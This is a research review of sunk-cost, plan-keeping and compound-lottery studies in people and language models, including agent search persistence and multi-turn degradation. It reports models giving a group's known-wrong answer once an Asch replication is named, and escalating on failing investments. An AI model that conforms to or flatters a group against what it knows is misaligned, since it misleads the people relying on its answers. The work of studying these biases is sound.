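Evidence from the game show Deal or No Deal seems to point the other way. Contestants open boxes that eliminate possible prizes, and a "banker" repeatedly offers them a sure sum to stop. Cubitt and colleagues discuss an analysis by Post and colleagues (2008), who found that contestants' willingness to take risks varied with how lucky they had been earlier in the game. The model of sticky reference points comes from that analysis.

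The stakes are much larger than £14, but the show doesn't provide a clean comparison. Lucky and unlucky contestants have different prizes left and receive different offers, so they differ in the choices they face as well as in their histories. Post and colleagues used statistical methods to separate the two, so their conclusion depends partly on their model of how contestants choose. No one on the show faces the same choice without having played the earlier rounds. Producers may also select people who react dramatically, and the host and audience may treat lucky and unlucky contestants differently.

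### Sunk costs in people

The Nottingham students had paid nothing to reach their choice, so their results don't conflict with the classic evidence that people are influenced by money they have already spent. In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) gave one group a question much like a choice inside a decision tree and another group a version with the earlier steps removed. The first group imagined running an airline that had spent most of a $10 million research budget on a plane that radar can't detect. The project was 90% complete when a rival began selling a better plane. About 85% said they would spend the last of the budget on finishing their plane. The second group was asked about spending $1 million on such a plane, with the same rival but no earlier investment, and only about 17% agreed.

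These decisions were imaginary, and people may have assumed a nearly finished plane was a safer investment than a new idea. Arkes and Blumer avoided both problems in an experiment with real theatre tickets. They randomly charged 60 people $15, $13 or $8 for the same season ticket. Over the first half of the season, those who paid full price went to an average of 4.1 plays, compared with 3.3 in each of the discounted groups. The random price carried no information about the plays, and everyone had the same performances still to come. However, the groups were small, and the difference was no longer significant in the second half of the season.

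Having made the earlier decision also seems to matter. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), Staw asked business students to divide research money between two parts of an imaginary company. Some had chosen which part to fund in an earlier round, while others learned that somebody else had chosen. When the funded part had since done badly, students who had chosen it gave it about $13 million of the next $20 million, while students who had not gave it an average of less than $10 million. Both groups saw the same poor results, so the results alone can't explain the difference. But students who had chosen that part may have thought more highly of its prospects from the start, which would give them a reason unrelated to sunk costs to keep funding it.

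## Whether past work and past answers sway language models

Researchers have also varied what a language model has spent, searched for or answered before it makes a choice. In some written scenarios a model ignores a past investment completely, and in others it keeps funding a failing division. Search agents are less likely to abandon an unproductive search when the record of it is in their context. These results appear to conflict, but the studies changed different things. A past investment often came with new information, a personal stake or a pattern to copy, and any of these could change a choice even if the investment itself had no effect.

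### Past investments in written scenarios

Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, asked gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, whether to continue or abandon various projects. Some versions of each case mentioned an earlier investment and others left it out. If sunk costs sway the model, it should choose to continue more often when the investment is mentioned. In people, the difference is about 35 percentage points, according to the estimate Bose used.

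Bose found no such difference in the model. The 12 conditions varied whether the project came from a textbook or was invented, whether the prompt named the experiment, and whether the model was given an agreeable persona, a disagreeable one or none. With 160 responses per condition, the effect was exactly zero in nine conditions and at most 1.9 points, in either direction, in the other three.

The test was easy, however, because the cases also stated that continuing had poor prospects and that abandoning the project would be more cost-effective. A model that takes this at face value will abandon the project nearly every time, whatever it reads about past spending, so the test would not detect a weak sunk-cost effect.

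Other evidence on written scenarios is mixed. Bose cites a 2026 study by Pagliaro in which sunk-cost effects were weak or negligible in all eight models tested. *CogBias* (2026) cites Malberg and colleagues as finding that models recommend continuing failing projects when the prompt mentions sunk costs, even when expected value favours stopping. Differences in wording could explain this disagreement, since wording contributed more uncertainty than random variation between responses did for most of the biases Pagliaro measured.

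### When the prompt names the experiment

Models are trained on text that describes many of the experiments researchers try on them, including the expected results. Bose tested how much this matters with Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which a person says which of several lines matches another after everyone else in the room has given the same wrong answer. About a third of people go along with the group.

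gpt-oss-120B never went along with the group when the prompt included no persona and no mention of Asch. When the prompt described the task as a replication of Asch's experiment, the model gave the group's wrong answer 83% of the time. In some of these responses, it stated the right answer and then gave the group's answer instead. In a version that replaced the lines with invented symbols, naming the experiment raised conformity from zero to 39%. Two Llama models hardly conformed whether or not the prompt named the experiment.

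The same thing happened with a choice between a sure outcome and a gamble. People tend to prefer the sure outcome when the results are described as gains, and the gamble when the same results are described as losses. The gap in gpt-oss-120B's choices between the two descriptions was 2 points without the label and 62 points with it.

The model may have been imitating the experiment's expected result, or it may have treated the label as an instruction. Bose did not test whether a model does the same when it recognises an experiment from the task alone. If so, this could affect the running example, because the common ratio effect is also a textbook result. A model that recognises the pair of gambles could reproduce the usual pattern of choices without having the corresponding preferences. However, naming the experiment did not produce a sunk-cost effect, so a label does not bring out every textbook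 bias.

### A failing division and a personal stake

*Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) adapted Staw's experiment for o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. The model played either an executive who had chosen which of two divisions received $10 million or a new executive who inherited that choice. Five years later, after good or bad results, it divided another $20 million between the divisions.

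| Results of the division funded first | Mean given to it if the model had chosen it | Mean given to it if a predecessor had chosen it |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | $4.65 million | $5.18 million |
| Good | $14.41 million | $14.19 million |

After bad results, the model cut funding to the division in both roles, and it gave slightly less to a division it had chosen itself. Staw's students gave more to a division they had chosen. The absence of escalation in the model doesn't establish branch independence, which would require it to give the same amount in both roles. The amounts differed by about half a million dollars, a statistically clear difference with 500 runs per condition.

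The earlier choice may not explain that difference, because the two roles also had different job prospects. The prompt warned the executive who had made the first decision that senior management was watching closely and that the job depended on sound judgement. Someone in that position has a reason to avoid backing a failing division again, whoever chose it first.

In another experiment, the model advised a vice-president who was making the decision. It never endorsed putting more money into a failing division, but it endorsed moving money away from a failing division in only 12.6% of runs, and away from a successful one in 85.8%. These rates make little sense as financial advice, so the responses may have been misclassified.

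The researchers found far more escalation when two copies of the model discussed the decision over three rounds of messages. Equal partners escalated in 99.2% of runs, compared with 46.2% when one copy decided and the other only advised. But in every run the executive had made the first investment and it had done badly, so the comparison measures the effect of the hierarchy. To show that the past investment mattered, the researchers would also have needed to test pairs that had inherited the failing division.

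The 99.2% figure also needs checking. The results table gives the same two numbers for the escalation rates and for the average share of money that went to the consumer products division. Those shares would imply an overall average of about 73%, but the paper reports 49%.

In the last experiment, o4-mini played a vice-president who had championed a division for over two decades and now had $50 million to split between it and another division. It gave the favored division an average of 69% of the money, although that division was declining and the other was gaining momentum. The vice-president's circumstances included a divorce, a child's tuition fees, a threatened reputation, an insecure job and stock options tied to the declining division.

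Those options give the vice-president a forward-looking reason to invest. If they become more valuable when the division recovers, an executive who cares about their own wealth may want to fund it even if they joined the company yesterday. Funding it for that reason may be bad for the company, but it is not a sunk-cost error. The researchers did not test a version without the personal pressures, or one in which the vice-president had the same options but no history with the division, so the 69% could come from the vice-president's options, reputation or past, or from the model's idea of how such a character behaves.

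### Ten steps down a dead end

These scenarios describe the past in a sentence or two, but an agent at work has a longer record of its own queries and their results. Xiao and Yu (2026) tested whether such a record keeps an agent on an unproductive path in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*.

They built small collections of documents about fictional people and organisations, each with a question whose answer required a chain of four documents. One question was which organisation the curator of an event called the Norwick Trials had founded. The correct trail leads from the event to a delegation, then to the delegation's leader, who was the curator, and finally to the answer, Cobalt Laboratories. Another trail leads from the organising committee to Ilsa Kalvane and a company called Meridian Analytics, but never connects to the answer.

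Before the agent started, the researchers added ten searches along the dead-end trail to its history, with the results the search tool would have returned. The agent then had 12 tool calls of its own, however long the invented history was. The researchers counted the agent as switching strategy if at least one of its own searches returned mostly documents from the productive trail.

Comparing these agents with agents that had no history would mix two effects, because ten extra steps also make the context longer, and models often do worse with long contexts. Xiao and Yu therefore added a neutral history of ten searches with the same structure and almost the same length, which returned only documents unrelated to either trail. If *a* is the share of runs with a switch after no history, *b* the share after the neutral history and *c* the share after the dead end, then:

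*a* − *c* = (*a* − *b*) + (*b* − *c*)

The first bracket is the effect of having any history of that length, and the second is the added effect of the dead end. Qwen3-Next, an open-weight Alibaba model, switched 100% of the time with no history, 87% after neutral steps, and 23.5% after dead-end steps. The length of the history accounts for 13 points of the 76.5-point drop, and the dead end accounts for the other 63.5.

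The other models switched in every run with no history and in every run after neutral steps, so the dead end caused their whole drop in switching. The last two columns of the table come from a separate experiment in which agents followed a dead end themselves.

| Model | Switched after neutral steps | Switched after dead-end steps | Drop in points | Reached a free search after their own dead end | Switched, of those that reached one |
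|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 87.0% | 23.5% | 63.5 | 12.5% | 96.0% |
| GLM-5 | 100% | 82.6% | 17.4 | 24.4% | 79.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 85.0% | 15.0 | 99.5% | 85.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 92.0% | 8.0 | 62.5% | 77.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 92.5% | 7.5 | 21.5% | 79.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 93.3% | 6.7 | 38.8% | 48.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 95.0% | 5.0 | 58.5% | 85.5% |
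| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100% | 96.4% | 3.6 | 58.5% | 81.2% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 100% | 100% | 0.0 | 83.0% | 99.4% |

The dead end significantly reduced switching in eight of the nine models, though all but Qwen3-Next still switched in more than 80% of runs. The measure may understate the dead end's effect, because an agent that wasted 10 of its 12 calls on the dead end and then made one productive search would still count as having switched.

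A tenth model, Claude Fable 5, is missing because its safety layer blocks invented tool histories. In practice, this limits experiments that rely on such histories.

In the separate experiment, the researchers rigged the agent's first five searches to favour documents from the dead-end trail, rather than inventing a history, and then let the search tool work normally. This comes closer to an agent's real past, but the results are hard to interpret because many agents stopped before they reached a normal search. Qwen3-Next reached one in only 25 of its 200 runs, and it switched in 24 of those. Those 25 runs may have been unusual, since the agent had not settled for an answer from the dead-end documents. The rigged searches also used up part of the agent's budget, and there was no neutral version to measure how often agents would have switched after five harmless searches.

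### Wasted effort, a false lead or copying

Xiao and Yu designed this test as a search version of the sunk-cost experiments, but the drop in switching may not be a response to wasted effort. The neutral history contained just as many useless steps but did not commit the agent to any particular trail, so an agent reluctant to write off its work would have had nothing to persist with. A test of effort alone would give two agents the same dead-end documents, one after two searches and the other after ten.

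Xiao and Yu varied the number of dead-end steps, but each extra step also showed the agent more of the trail. Qwen3-Next's switching had already dropped sharply after two steps. Two searches are a small investment, so the content of the trail probably mattered more than the effort.

The trail may simply have misled the agents. Someone looking for the founder of an organisation could reasonably think a member of the event's organising committee was worth investigating. After the invented searches, the prompt also included an instruction to continue from where the agent had left off. An agent that takes the trail for a promising lead and follows this instruction has misjudged the evidence, and would do so even if someone else had done the searching.

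Another of their comparisons supports this explanation. The researchers put a summary of the searches in the prompt instead of writing the searches into the agent's history, and described it either as the agent's own work so far or as notes from a previous assistant. They detected no difference in switching between the two descriptions for any of the ten models, and for eight of them the data rule out a difference of more than 5 points either way. Qwen3-Next switched 8 points less often after the *other* assistant's work, though this could be chance. In Staw's experiment, by contrast, having made the earlier decision mattered a great deal. The researchers' comparison is not conclusive, because a model may not treat work as its own just because the prompt describes it that way.

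An agent may also copy what is in its context. Models tend to continue patterns, which is one proposed cause of the goal drift in long investment tasks, and a history of ten queries about a committee makes an eleventh more likely. Several studies have found that models repeat mistakes in this way:

- In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), models made more errors after seeing errors in their own earlier turns. When the researchers inserted more errors into the history, accuracy at the hundredth turn fell further, which the length of the context can't explain. Larger models were no less affected.
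- In *Pigeonholing* (2026), more than 75% of the wrong answers that seven open-weight models gave to multiple-choice science questions repeated a mistake already in the context. With three wrong options per question, a model that ignored a single earlier mistake would repeat it in about a third of its errors. Even randomly chosen mistakes had this effect, and models became more confident after seeing earlier answers.
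- *Contextual Drag* (2026) looked at cases in which a model had correctly judged a draft solution to be wrong. On an arithmetic puzzle, GPT-OSS-20B still did much worse with the draft in its context than without it, while Nvidia's Nemotron models partly recovered.

The last result may help explain why Zhang and colleagues' agents kept using a search tool whose results they had just called useless, since recognising that past work is bad does not always remove its influence.

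Giving an agent a plain list of the dead-end documents can help show whether it has been misled or is copying its earlier searches. If it has been misled, the list should hold it back about as much as the full record of searches. If it is copying, the list should have less effect, because it contains no queries to imitate. In both cases the agent's past has changed its behaviour, which may matter more to a developer than the cause. Neither is a sunk-cost effect, though, because that would be a reaction to the effort itself.

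### Earlier answers in view

An earlier answer can influence a later one in the same way that earlier work can. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked models which of two latitudes was right for a city. They then asked for a final answer, often after giving the model advice from another (fictitious) model. In some runs the model could see its first answer, and in others the researchers replaced it with "xx".

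Gemma 3 12B, a small open-weight Google model, changed its first answer in 13.1% of cases when it could see that answer and in 32.5% when it could not. It never changed a visible answer when it received no advice. Part of the gap is expected, because a model that can't see its first answer has to choose again, and random sampling will sometimes produce a different choice. A model that keeps a visible answer may therefore just be repeating it.

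In a further experiment, the prompt attributed the first answer to another model. Gemma then changed the answer at almost the same rate whether or not it could see it (33.2% and 31.3%). Gemma stuck only to an answer it took to be its own, even though a second model's opinion is at least as informative as Gemma's own earlier guess.

This seems to contradict Xiao and Yu's finding that the owner of past work doesn't matter. However, the two studies used different models, and an earlier answer gives a model a position to stick to, which a list of searches doesn't. The latitude result suggests that a model could also match a plan it stated earlier in a conversation just by repeating itself.

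Models don't always stick to an earlier answer, even when they can see it. Gibson, Crosse and colleagues (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Updates*, asked four models which of two patients a hospital should treat first. In one comparison, Person A had an 85% chance of successful treatment and Person B an 82.5% chance, and both would benefit equally from success. Each model divided 100% between the patients to show how strongly it favoured each. It then answered again after learning, for example, that Person B was a primary caregiver and Person A had no dependents.

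In one arrangement, the second question came in the same conversation, so the model could see its first answer. In the other, a fresh copy received the original case and the new sentence together. For each of eight personal characteristics, the researchers compared how far the sentence moved each model towards Person B in the two arrangements. The difference was statistically significant in 16 of the 32 comparisons, whereas chance alone would produce one or two.

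In 11 of the 16 differences, the sentence moved the model further towards Person B when the first answer was visible. Telling GPT-5-mini that Person B was a caregiver, for example, raised the share of runs that favoured Person B by 81 percentage points when the first answer was visible and by 2.5 points when it was not. In the other five, the sentence had a stronger effect on the fresh copy, which could not see the first answer. Four of those five came from DeepSeek V4 Flash, which tended to stay with its first answer when it could see it, as in the latitude task.

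Having to answer twice was not enough to change the models' answers. Gibson and colleagues found no significant shift when they repeated the case word for word, or when they added only that one patient's case number was odd and the other's even. They suggest that the models read too much into the new sentence. When someone repeats a question with one added fact, that fact is presumably supposed to matter.

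On that reading, the models are responding to how the information arrived, not to their own past choice. The design can't separate the two explanations, because the fresh copy saw neither an earlier answer nor a later message headed "additional information". It would help to add a third condition that keeps the two messages but hides the first answer as Kumaran and colleagues did. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, however, showed no shift in brief checks under the conditions most likely to produce one.

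### Staying with a chosen goal

Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, compared models with people on an existing task for studying sunk costs. The player fills fishing nets with crab, octopus or fish and earns a point for every full net. In each of 300 rounds, the game offers a quantity of each animal, and the player picks one. A net can hold only one kind of animal, so a player who switches loses everything in it. The quantities offered change gradually from round to round and sometimes jump.

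An agent that ignored its past catch would play this game badly, because the catch affects how many more rounds it needs to fill the net. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a net with a capacity of 33 holds 20 crabs, and that every round offers 3 crabs or 11 fish. Finishing the crabs would take five rounds, but starting again with fish would take only three, so the player should switch. If the net held 28 crabs, finishing would take two rounds, so the player should stay with crabs.

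To allow for this, the researchers calculated how much better switching would be than staying at each point. They then estimated how large that advantage had to be before a player was as likely to switch as to stay. This indifference point is zero for an ideal player and positive for one who stays too long.

| Player | Indifference point | Nets filled |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.17 | 38.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.49 | 39.0 |
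| Qwen3 32B | 2.67 | 34.1 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 4.55 | 36.7 |
| Centaur, trained on psychology experiments | −1.68 | 20.1 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 is not in the table because it rarely switched. It kept its first choice of animal throughout 30 of its 40 games and switched once in each of the other 10.

Gemini's persistence did not differ significantly from people's, although Gemini may have seen the human data in training, since they were public. A model could also persist in this game for reasons other than past effort. It could misjudge how long each net will take, or repeat its earlier choices because the prompt lists them. Repetition is a serious possibility for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which also chose the same goal repeatedly in the study's main task, where switching carried no penalty.

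The game could separate these explanations if some players started with 20 crabs in the net and others had to collect them. Once both groups had 20 crabs, their options would be identical, so any difference in switching would have to come from how they got the crabs.

### Chance events that carry no information

In all of these studies, the past consists of something the agent or somebody else did, whereas the branch that closes in version 2 of the running example is a chance event. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, came closest to testing the influence of such events. Six models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, started with $100 and played a slot machine that paid three times the bet with a probability of 30%. Each bet therefore lost 10% on average, so a model would have maximized its expected balance by stopping at once.

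Each spin was independent, so a model that knew the odds could learn nothing from a loss. Yet when the models could choose their own bets, the share of their remaining money that they bet rose by an average of 58% after a single loss and 28% after a single win. When every bet had to be $10, the share rose by 10% after a loss, which is roughly what the smaller balance alone would produce. A $10 bet is 10% of $100 but 11% of the $90 left after one loss.

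The 58% figure exaggerates the reaction, because the researchers counted every fall in the share as zero. A model that picked $10 or $20 at random each time would show an average rise of about 25% even if its balance never changed, since a quarter of its bets would be double the previous one. Random variation also affects the figure for wins, but its effect can't easily be subtracted, because a win increases the balance and a loss reduces it.

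Another experiment gives stronger evidence that the models were reacting to results. With the same $70 limit, Llama 3.1 8B went bankrupt in 5% of games when it had to keep its first bet and in 85% when it could choose again every round. Copying probably explains little of this behaviour. When the researchers showed models an example game in which the player kept raising the bet, bankruptcies increased in only one of six combinations of model and betting rule.

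Even so, a loss at the slot machine is an imperfect example of a closed-off branch, because it leaves the agent with less money. Where the prompt did not state the odds, a series of losses is also evidence about the machine. A better test would always state the odds and reset the balance to $100 after each spin, so that only the record of a loss remained.

None of these studies isolates the effect of a closed-off chance branch that carries no information, as comparing versions 1 and 2 of the running example would.

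## Treating a sequence of choices and a single choice alike

Researchers often measure a language model's attitude to risk with single questions, but an agent carrying out a task faces risks in stages. Its answers carry over to such tasks only if it satisfies one-shot equivalence, meaning that it chooses the same way whether a decision is presented in stages or all at once. An agent may keep its plans and ignore closed-off branches yet still fail this condition.

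### From a decision tree to a pair of percentages

Turning version 3, the choice before the risk, into a single choice takes two steps.

In version 4, unlike in version 3, the agent chooses a whole plan at once, picking a complete lottery instead of a move inside a tree.

The other step is reduction, which removes the stages. Lotito quotes the standard rule from a 1957 book by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa: multiply the probabilities along each path, then add up the paths that end in the same outcome. For the lottery with the £14 prize, this gives:

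- **£14:** 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2
- **Nothing, after surviving:** 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05
- **Nothing, without surviving:** 0.75
- **Nothing in total:** 0.05 + 0.75 = 0.8

The other lottery pays £8 with probability 0.25 × 1 = 0.25, and nothing otherwise. These are the options in version 5.

An agent can go wrong at the step from version 3 to version 4 without doing any arithmetic. Kahneman and Tversky noticed that people comparing two options often disregard what the options share, which they called the isolation effect. Both plans in the running example share the opening risk. An agent that disregards it sees only the plain choice and may take the £8 as if it were certain, although it will probably get nothing. The wording of version 3 makes this more likely, because the question is what the agent would choose *if* it survives. Version 4 includes the opening risk in each lottery's description, so the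 same agent may take it into account and switch to the £14.

### Multiplying and merging

Reduction involves two operations, multiplying the probabilities and combining identical outcomes, and people may accept one but not the other. Schmidt and Seidl (2014), in *Reconsidering the common ratio effect*, tested them separately by adding a version in which the probabilities are already multiplied but the two ways of winning nothing are still listed apart. They gave each of 162 economics undergraduates at Kiel University one of four questionnaires, then drew numbered marbles from an urn and paid the winners in cash.

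| Questionnaire | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | €3 for sure | €4 with probability 0.8 |
| Two-stage | 0.25 chance of a second draw, which pays €3 | 0.25 chance of a second draw, which pays €4 with probability 0.8 |
| Split | €3 with probability 0.25 | €4 with probability 0.2, nothing with probability 0.05, nothing with probability 0.75 |
| Merged | €3 with probability 0.25 | €4 with probability 0.2, nothing with probability 0.8 |

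The students showed the common ratio effect between the plain and merged questionnaires. Schmidt and Seidl traced it to the last row, where the two chances of nothing are merged. Adding the opening risk and multiplying the probabilities made no systematic difference to the students' choices. Merging may matter because the split list shows two ways for the riskier option to fail and only one for the safer option. Someone who gives some weight to each line, whatever its probability, will find the riskier option worse when its failures take up two lines.

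Only about 40 students answered each questionnaire, so the experiment could easily have missed a true gap of 20 percentage points between two groups. It is therefore better evidence that merging has an effect than that multiplying has no effect.

In the running example, both operations happen between versions 4 and 5. An agent that multiplies perfectly but reacts to the number of lines in a list would fail that step, and an experimenter would wrongly conclude that it had trouble with stages. The experimenter could catch this mistake by adding the split list as an extra version, which requires only a new prompt for a language model.

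### Reasons not to reduce

Reduction involves a claim about preferences as well as arithmetic. Multiplying the probabilities shows that two lotteries have the same overall chances, but not that an agent must care only about those chances. Lotito points out that the usual proof that Allais's choices violate the independence axiom relies on this further claim about preferences, because it has to rewrite one-stage lotteries as two-stage ones.

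An agent can prefer one version to the other without making a mistake, because it might care about when it learns the outcome. Suppose the staged lottery holds its first draw on Monday and its second on Friday, while the single draw takes place on Friday. In the staged lottery, the agent has a 0.75 chance of learning on Monday that it will get nothing, so it can make other arrangements without waiting until Friday. An agent that dislikes suspense could also prefer the staged version, while one that enjoys hoping could prefer the single draw.

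Nebout (2014), in *Sequential decision making without independence*, distinguishes being neutral about when uncertainty resolves from carrying out the strategy chosen at the start, since economists have used "dynamic consistency" for both. For example, someone who would pay to learn an outcome early may still follow their original plan.

Caring about the timing of the draws is hard to defend when both happen within seconds of each other, as they do in most laboratories. It is even harder to defend for a language model that reads about two draws in a prompt and answers before either takes place, because the model has no chance to use an early result. The model might still choose as a person who cared about timing would, but a developer would have little reason to respect that preference.

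Another explanation for a failure to reduce is that the multiplication is hard, but this wouldn't justify the failure and probably isn't the full explanation even for people. *Negative recency, randomization device choice, and reduction of compound lotteries* describes an experiment in which people were not indifferent between real-money lotteries that reduction treats as equal, even when the experimenters controlled for limits on their ability to calculate. Their choices were consistent with a distorted view of conditional probability, of the kind behind the gambler's fallacy. Someone who has survived the opening risk might feel that their luck is due to run out and treat the 0.8 chance as if it were 0.7. They would then put the overall chance of £14 at 0.175, even if they multiplied correctly. Telling people that the draws are independent might correct this false belief about the second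 draw.

Paying for one randomly selected choice out of several can also create an apparent failure, because even version 5 then has an earlier stage that decides whether the answer counts. Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout (2012), in *Reduction of Compound Lotteries with Objective Probabilities*, used both this procedure and a single paid choice per person, and found no violations of reduction among people who made only one choice. This agrees with the result from Schmidt and Seidl, whose students also made one choice each.

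### Testing one person on everything

*When Allais meets Ulysses* reports an experiment that gave the same people problems testing plan-keeping, branch independence, reduction and the independence axiom. This design can show whether the people who fail to reduce are also the ones who drop their plans, which comparing groups can't. The experiment also varied the probabilities and prizes. The probabilities had an important influence on violations of reduction and plan-keeping, while the size of the prizes affected violations of branch independence. In the running example, changing the 0.25 chance of survival might therefore make someone start dropping plans, and changing the £14 might make them start reacting to closed-off branches. Finding no violations with one set of numbers is little evidence that there would be none with another.

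More than a quarter of the participants satisfied the independence axiom but violated two of the three other requirements. For example, someone might take the £8 in versions 1 and 2, plan to gamble in version 3, and take the £8 again in version 5. That person fails both timing independence and reduction, but satisfies the independence axiom because the choices in versions 1 and 5 match.

Random slips could produce many such people. If everyone had consistent preferences but gave the wrong answer one time in five, independently in each of the four versions, about 27% would give the same answer in versions 1 and 5 but a different one somewhere in between. That slip rate is high but not absurd. It would make people change their answer to a repeated question 32% of the time, and Busemeyer and colleagues saw rates of up to 31%. The figure of more than a quarter is therefore hard to interpret without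 knowing how often the same people changed their answers to identical problems.

*Are Non-Expected Utility individuals really Dynamically Inconsistent?* (Nebout and Willinger, 2014) also classified individuals by the requirement they violated. Most of those who departed from expected utility still made consistent choices over time. The paper calls this a theoretical puzzle, but it is compatible with the proof that such people must violate at least one requirement, because they could have been reacting to closed-off branches or failing to reduce compound lotteries. The 1998 experiment by Cubitt and colleagues found violations of timing independence instead. People evidently don't all violate the same requirement, which is one more reason to test each language model on every version instead of assuming that it will fail where students did.

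### Accumulator gambles

People may choose differently in a staged problem than in a single choice partly because of what they feel along the way. Someone reading a description of two lotteries doesn't feel the thrill of surviving a round. Cubitt and Sugden (2001), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, tried to bring hope, fear, regret and elation into the laboratory with accumulator gambles, in which a bettor stakes the winnings from one gamble on the next and loses everything with a single loss.

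An accumulator is a natural test of one-shot equivalence because the same bet can be offered in stages or as a single choice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bettor has a 0.8 chance of winning each round and doubles their money with each win. Someone who starts with £1 and stays in for four rounds has a 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.41 chance of £16. They could decide after each win whether to go on, commit to four rounds at the start, or choose between £1 and a 0.41 chance of £16. If only the final chances and prizes matter, a person who goes for the £16 in one form should do so in the others.

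The results were inconsistent with the orthodox theory of dynamic choice and cast doubt on how far the effects in earlier experiments would generalise. The way a risk unfolds therefore seems to matter as well as its odds. Cubitt and colleagues add that the accumulator experiment produced more evidence against other principles of dynamic choice than against branch independence.

An experimenter who tests a language model faces a similar decision about realism. The experimenter can state in the prompt that the model has survived a risk, or have the model call a tool that makes the draw and returns the result. The model gets the same information either way, but only the tool call gives it a sequence of events to react to.

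### One instruction spread over several messages

The largest known gap between staged and single presentation in language models comes from tasks with right answers, not from gambles. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split each of 600 instructions from existing tests into pieces. One instruction asks how long Jay will need to have 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the staged form, the user's first message asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, and the other facts arrive one message at a time. The right answer is five hours, but a model that answers before the user mentions the melting will give three.

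Another language model played the user and chose which piece to reveal next. Across 15 models, six kinds of task and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, performance averaged 39% lower when the instruction arrived in pieces. The paper gives smaller figures in places, but 39% matches its results table. Performance dropped on every task for every model, including the strongest tested, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

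The control for this comparison put all the pieces into one message as a list. Models then kept 95.1% of their performance on the original instruction, so nearly all of the loss came from spreading the pieces over several turns rather than from the rewording.

Giving models an instruction in pieces mainly made them less reliable. Laban and Hayashi ran each conversation ten times and compared each model's good runs with its bad ones. The score near the top of the range fell by 16%, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points, so a model might do well in one run and fail in the next. In the two models they tested for this, splitting the instruction across two messages was enough to have this effect.

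The missing information can't account for all of it. In another condition, the user ended the conversation by restating everything in a single message. The model then had the complete instruction, as in the list, but it also had the earlier conversation.

| Model | Pieces listed in one message | Pieces over several turns | The same, with a full restatement at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 84.4 | 50.4 | 66.5 |
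| GPT-4o | 90.9 | 59.1 | 76.6 |

The restatement recovered only about half of the loss, and even this may overstate its effect, because it also gave the models another attempt at the answer. Something in the earlier conversation still hurt their performance. Laban and Hayashi found that models tend to answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions and then rely on those first attempts. Earlier work and earlier answers had a similar influence in the search and latitude tasks.

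In the running example, the agent knows the whole tree before it chooses anything, but Jay's helper doesn't know at first that snowballs melt. A model that changes its answer after learning this has not violated one-shot equivalence, because the two forms presented different problems until the model had all the information. The failure is that the model often doesn't give the right answer even with all the information.

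### Was the request misunderstood?

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. They argue that models can still do the task but misread what the user wants. A user who adds a detail without commenting on the model's last answer may be correcting that answer, but the model treats the lack of comment as approval. On this view, answering early is a sensible response to training that rewards helpfulness and discourages evasive replies.

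To test this, the researchers had a second model read the conversation between the user and the assistant and rewrite it as one complete request, which the assistant then answered. The second model followed rules that the researchers had drawn from pairs of failed conversations and successful single messages. The researchers used four of the six kinds of task and put the pieces in a logical order.

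| Model | One message | Pieces over several turns | Pieces rewritten as one request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

The 92.7 for GPT-5.2 should probably be 91.1, the average of its four task scores, but this correction hardly affects the comparison. A much newer model lost more than GPT-4o mini did, and a model that reasons at length before answering lost about as much. Stronger models released since then may have different losses.

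Rewriting the request recovered 20 to 24 points. Forgetting seems to play a small part, because giving GPT-4o mini a memory system raised its score by only 3 points and giving it a summary raised it by 1. But rewriting both makes the request clearer and keeps the assistant from seeing its own earlier answers. If those answers misled it, a fresh start would help even if it had understood the user. The researchers could distinguish these explanations by also placing the rewritten request at the end of the old conversation. It should recover the lost points there if misunderstanding is the problem, but not if the old answers are.

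Liu and colleagues also argue that larger models can't solve the problem because users leave out information the model needs. That may be true of real users, but in this test the pieces together contain the full instruction, and the rewriting model could not have recovered anything absent from the conversation.

### A case where the format made little difference

More turns don't always change what models do. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) gave 12 models stories about two patients who need the same scarce treatment, such as a donated kidney. They tested some of the models both with and without extended reasoning. One patient had contributed to their illness, for instance by smoking or drinking heavily. The models rated how responsible this patient was for the behaviour, the illness and missing out on the treatment, and said who should receive it.

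The models rated the patient about as responsible for the behaviour as people did, with average ratings of 4.43 and 4.42 out of 5. But people tended to favour the other patient, while the models usually chose to decide at random. In the main experiment, each model answered all the questions in one conversation that included its earlier answers. Hosseini and colleagues then asked each question in a separate conversation and reached qualitatively the same conclusions.

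This contrasts with the snowball problem. The conversation did not pull the models' decisions into line with their ratings, even though someone who has just called a patient responsible might feel bound to act on it. The effect was probably small because no important information arrived late. Each question made sense by itself and needed no facts from earlier ones. Laban and Hayashi call such conversations episodic and warn that they make models look better at handling several turns than they are.

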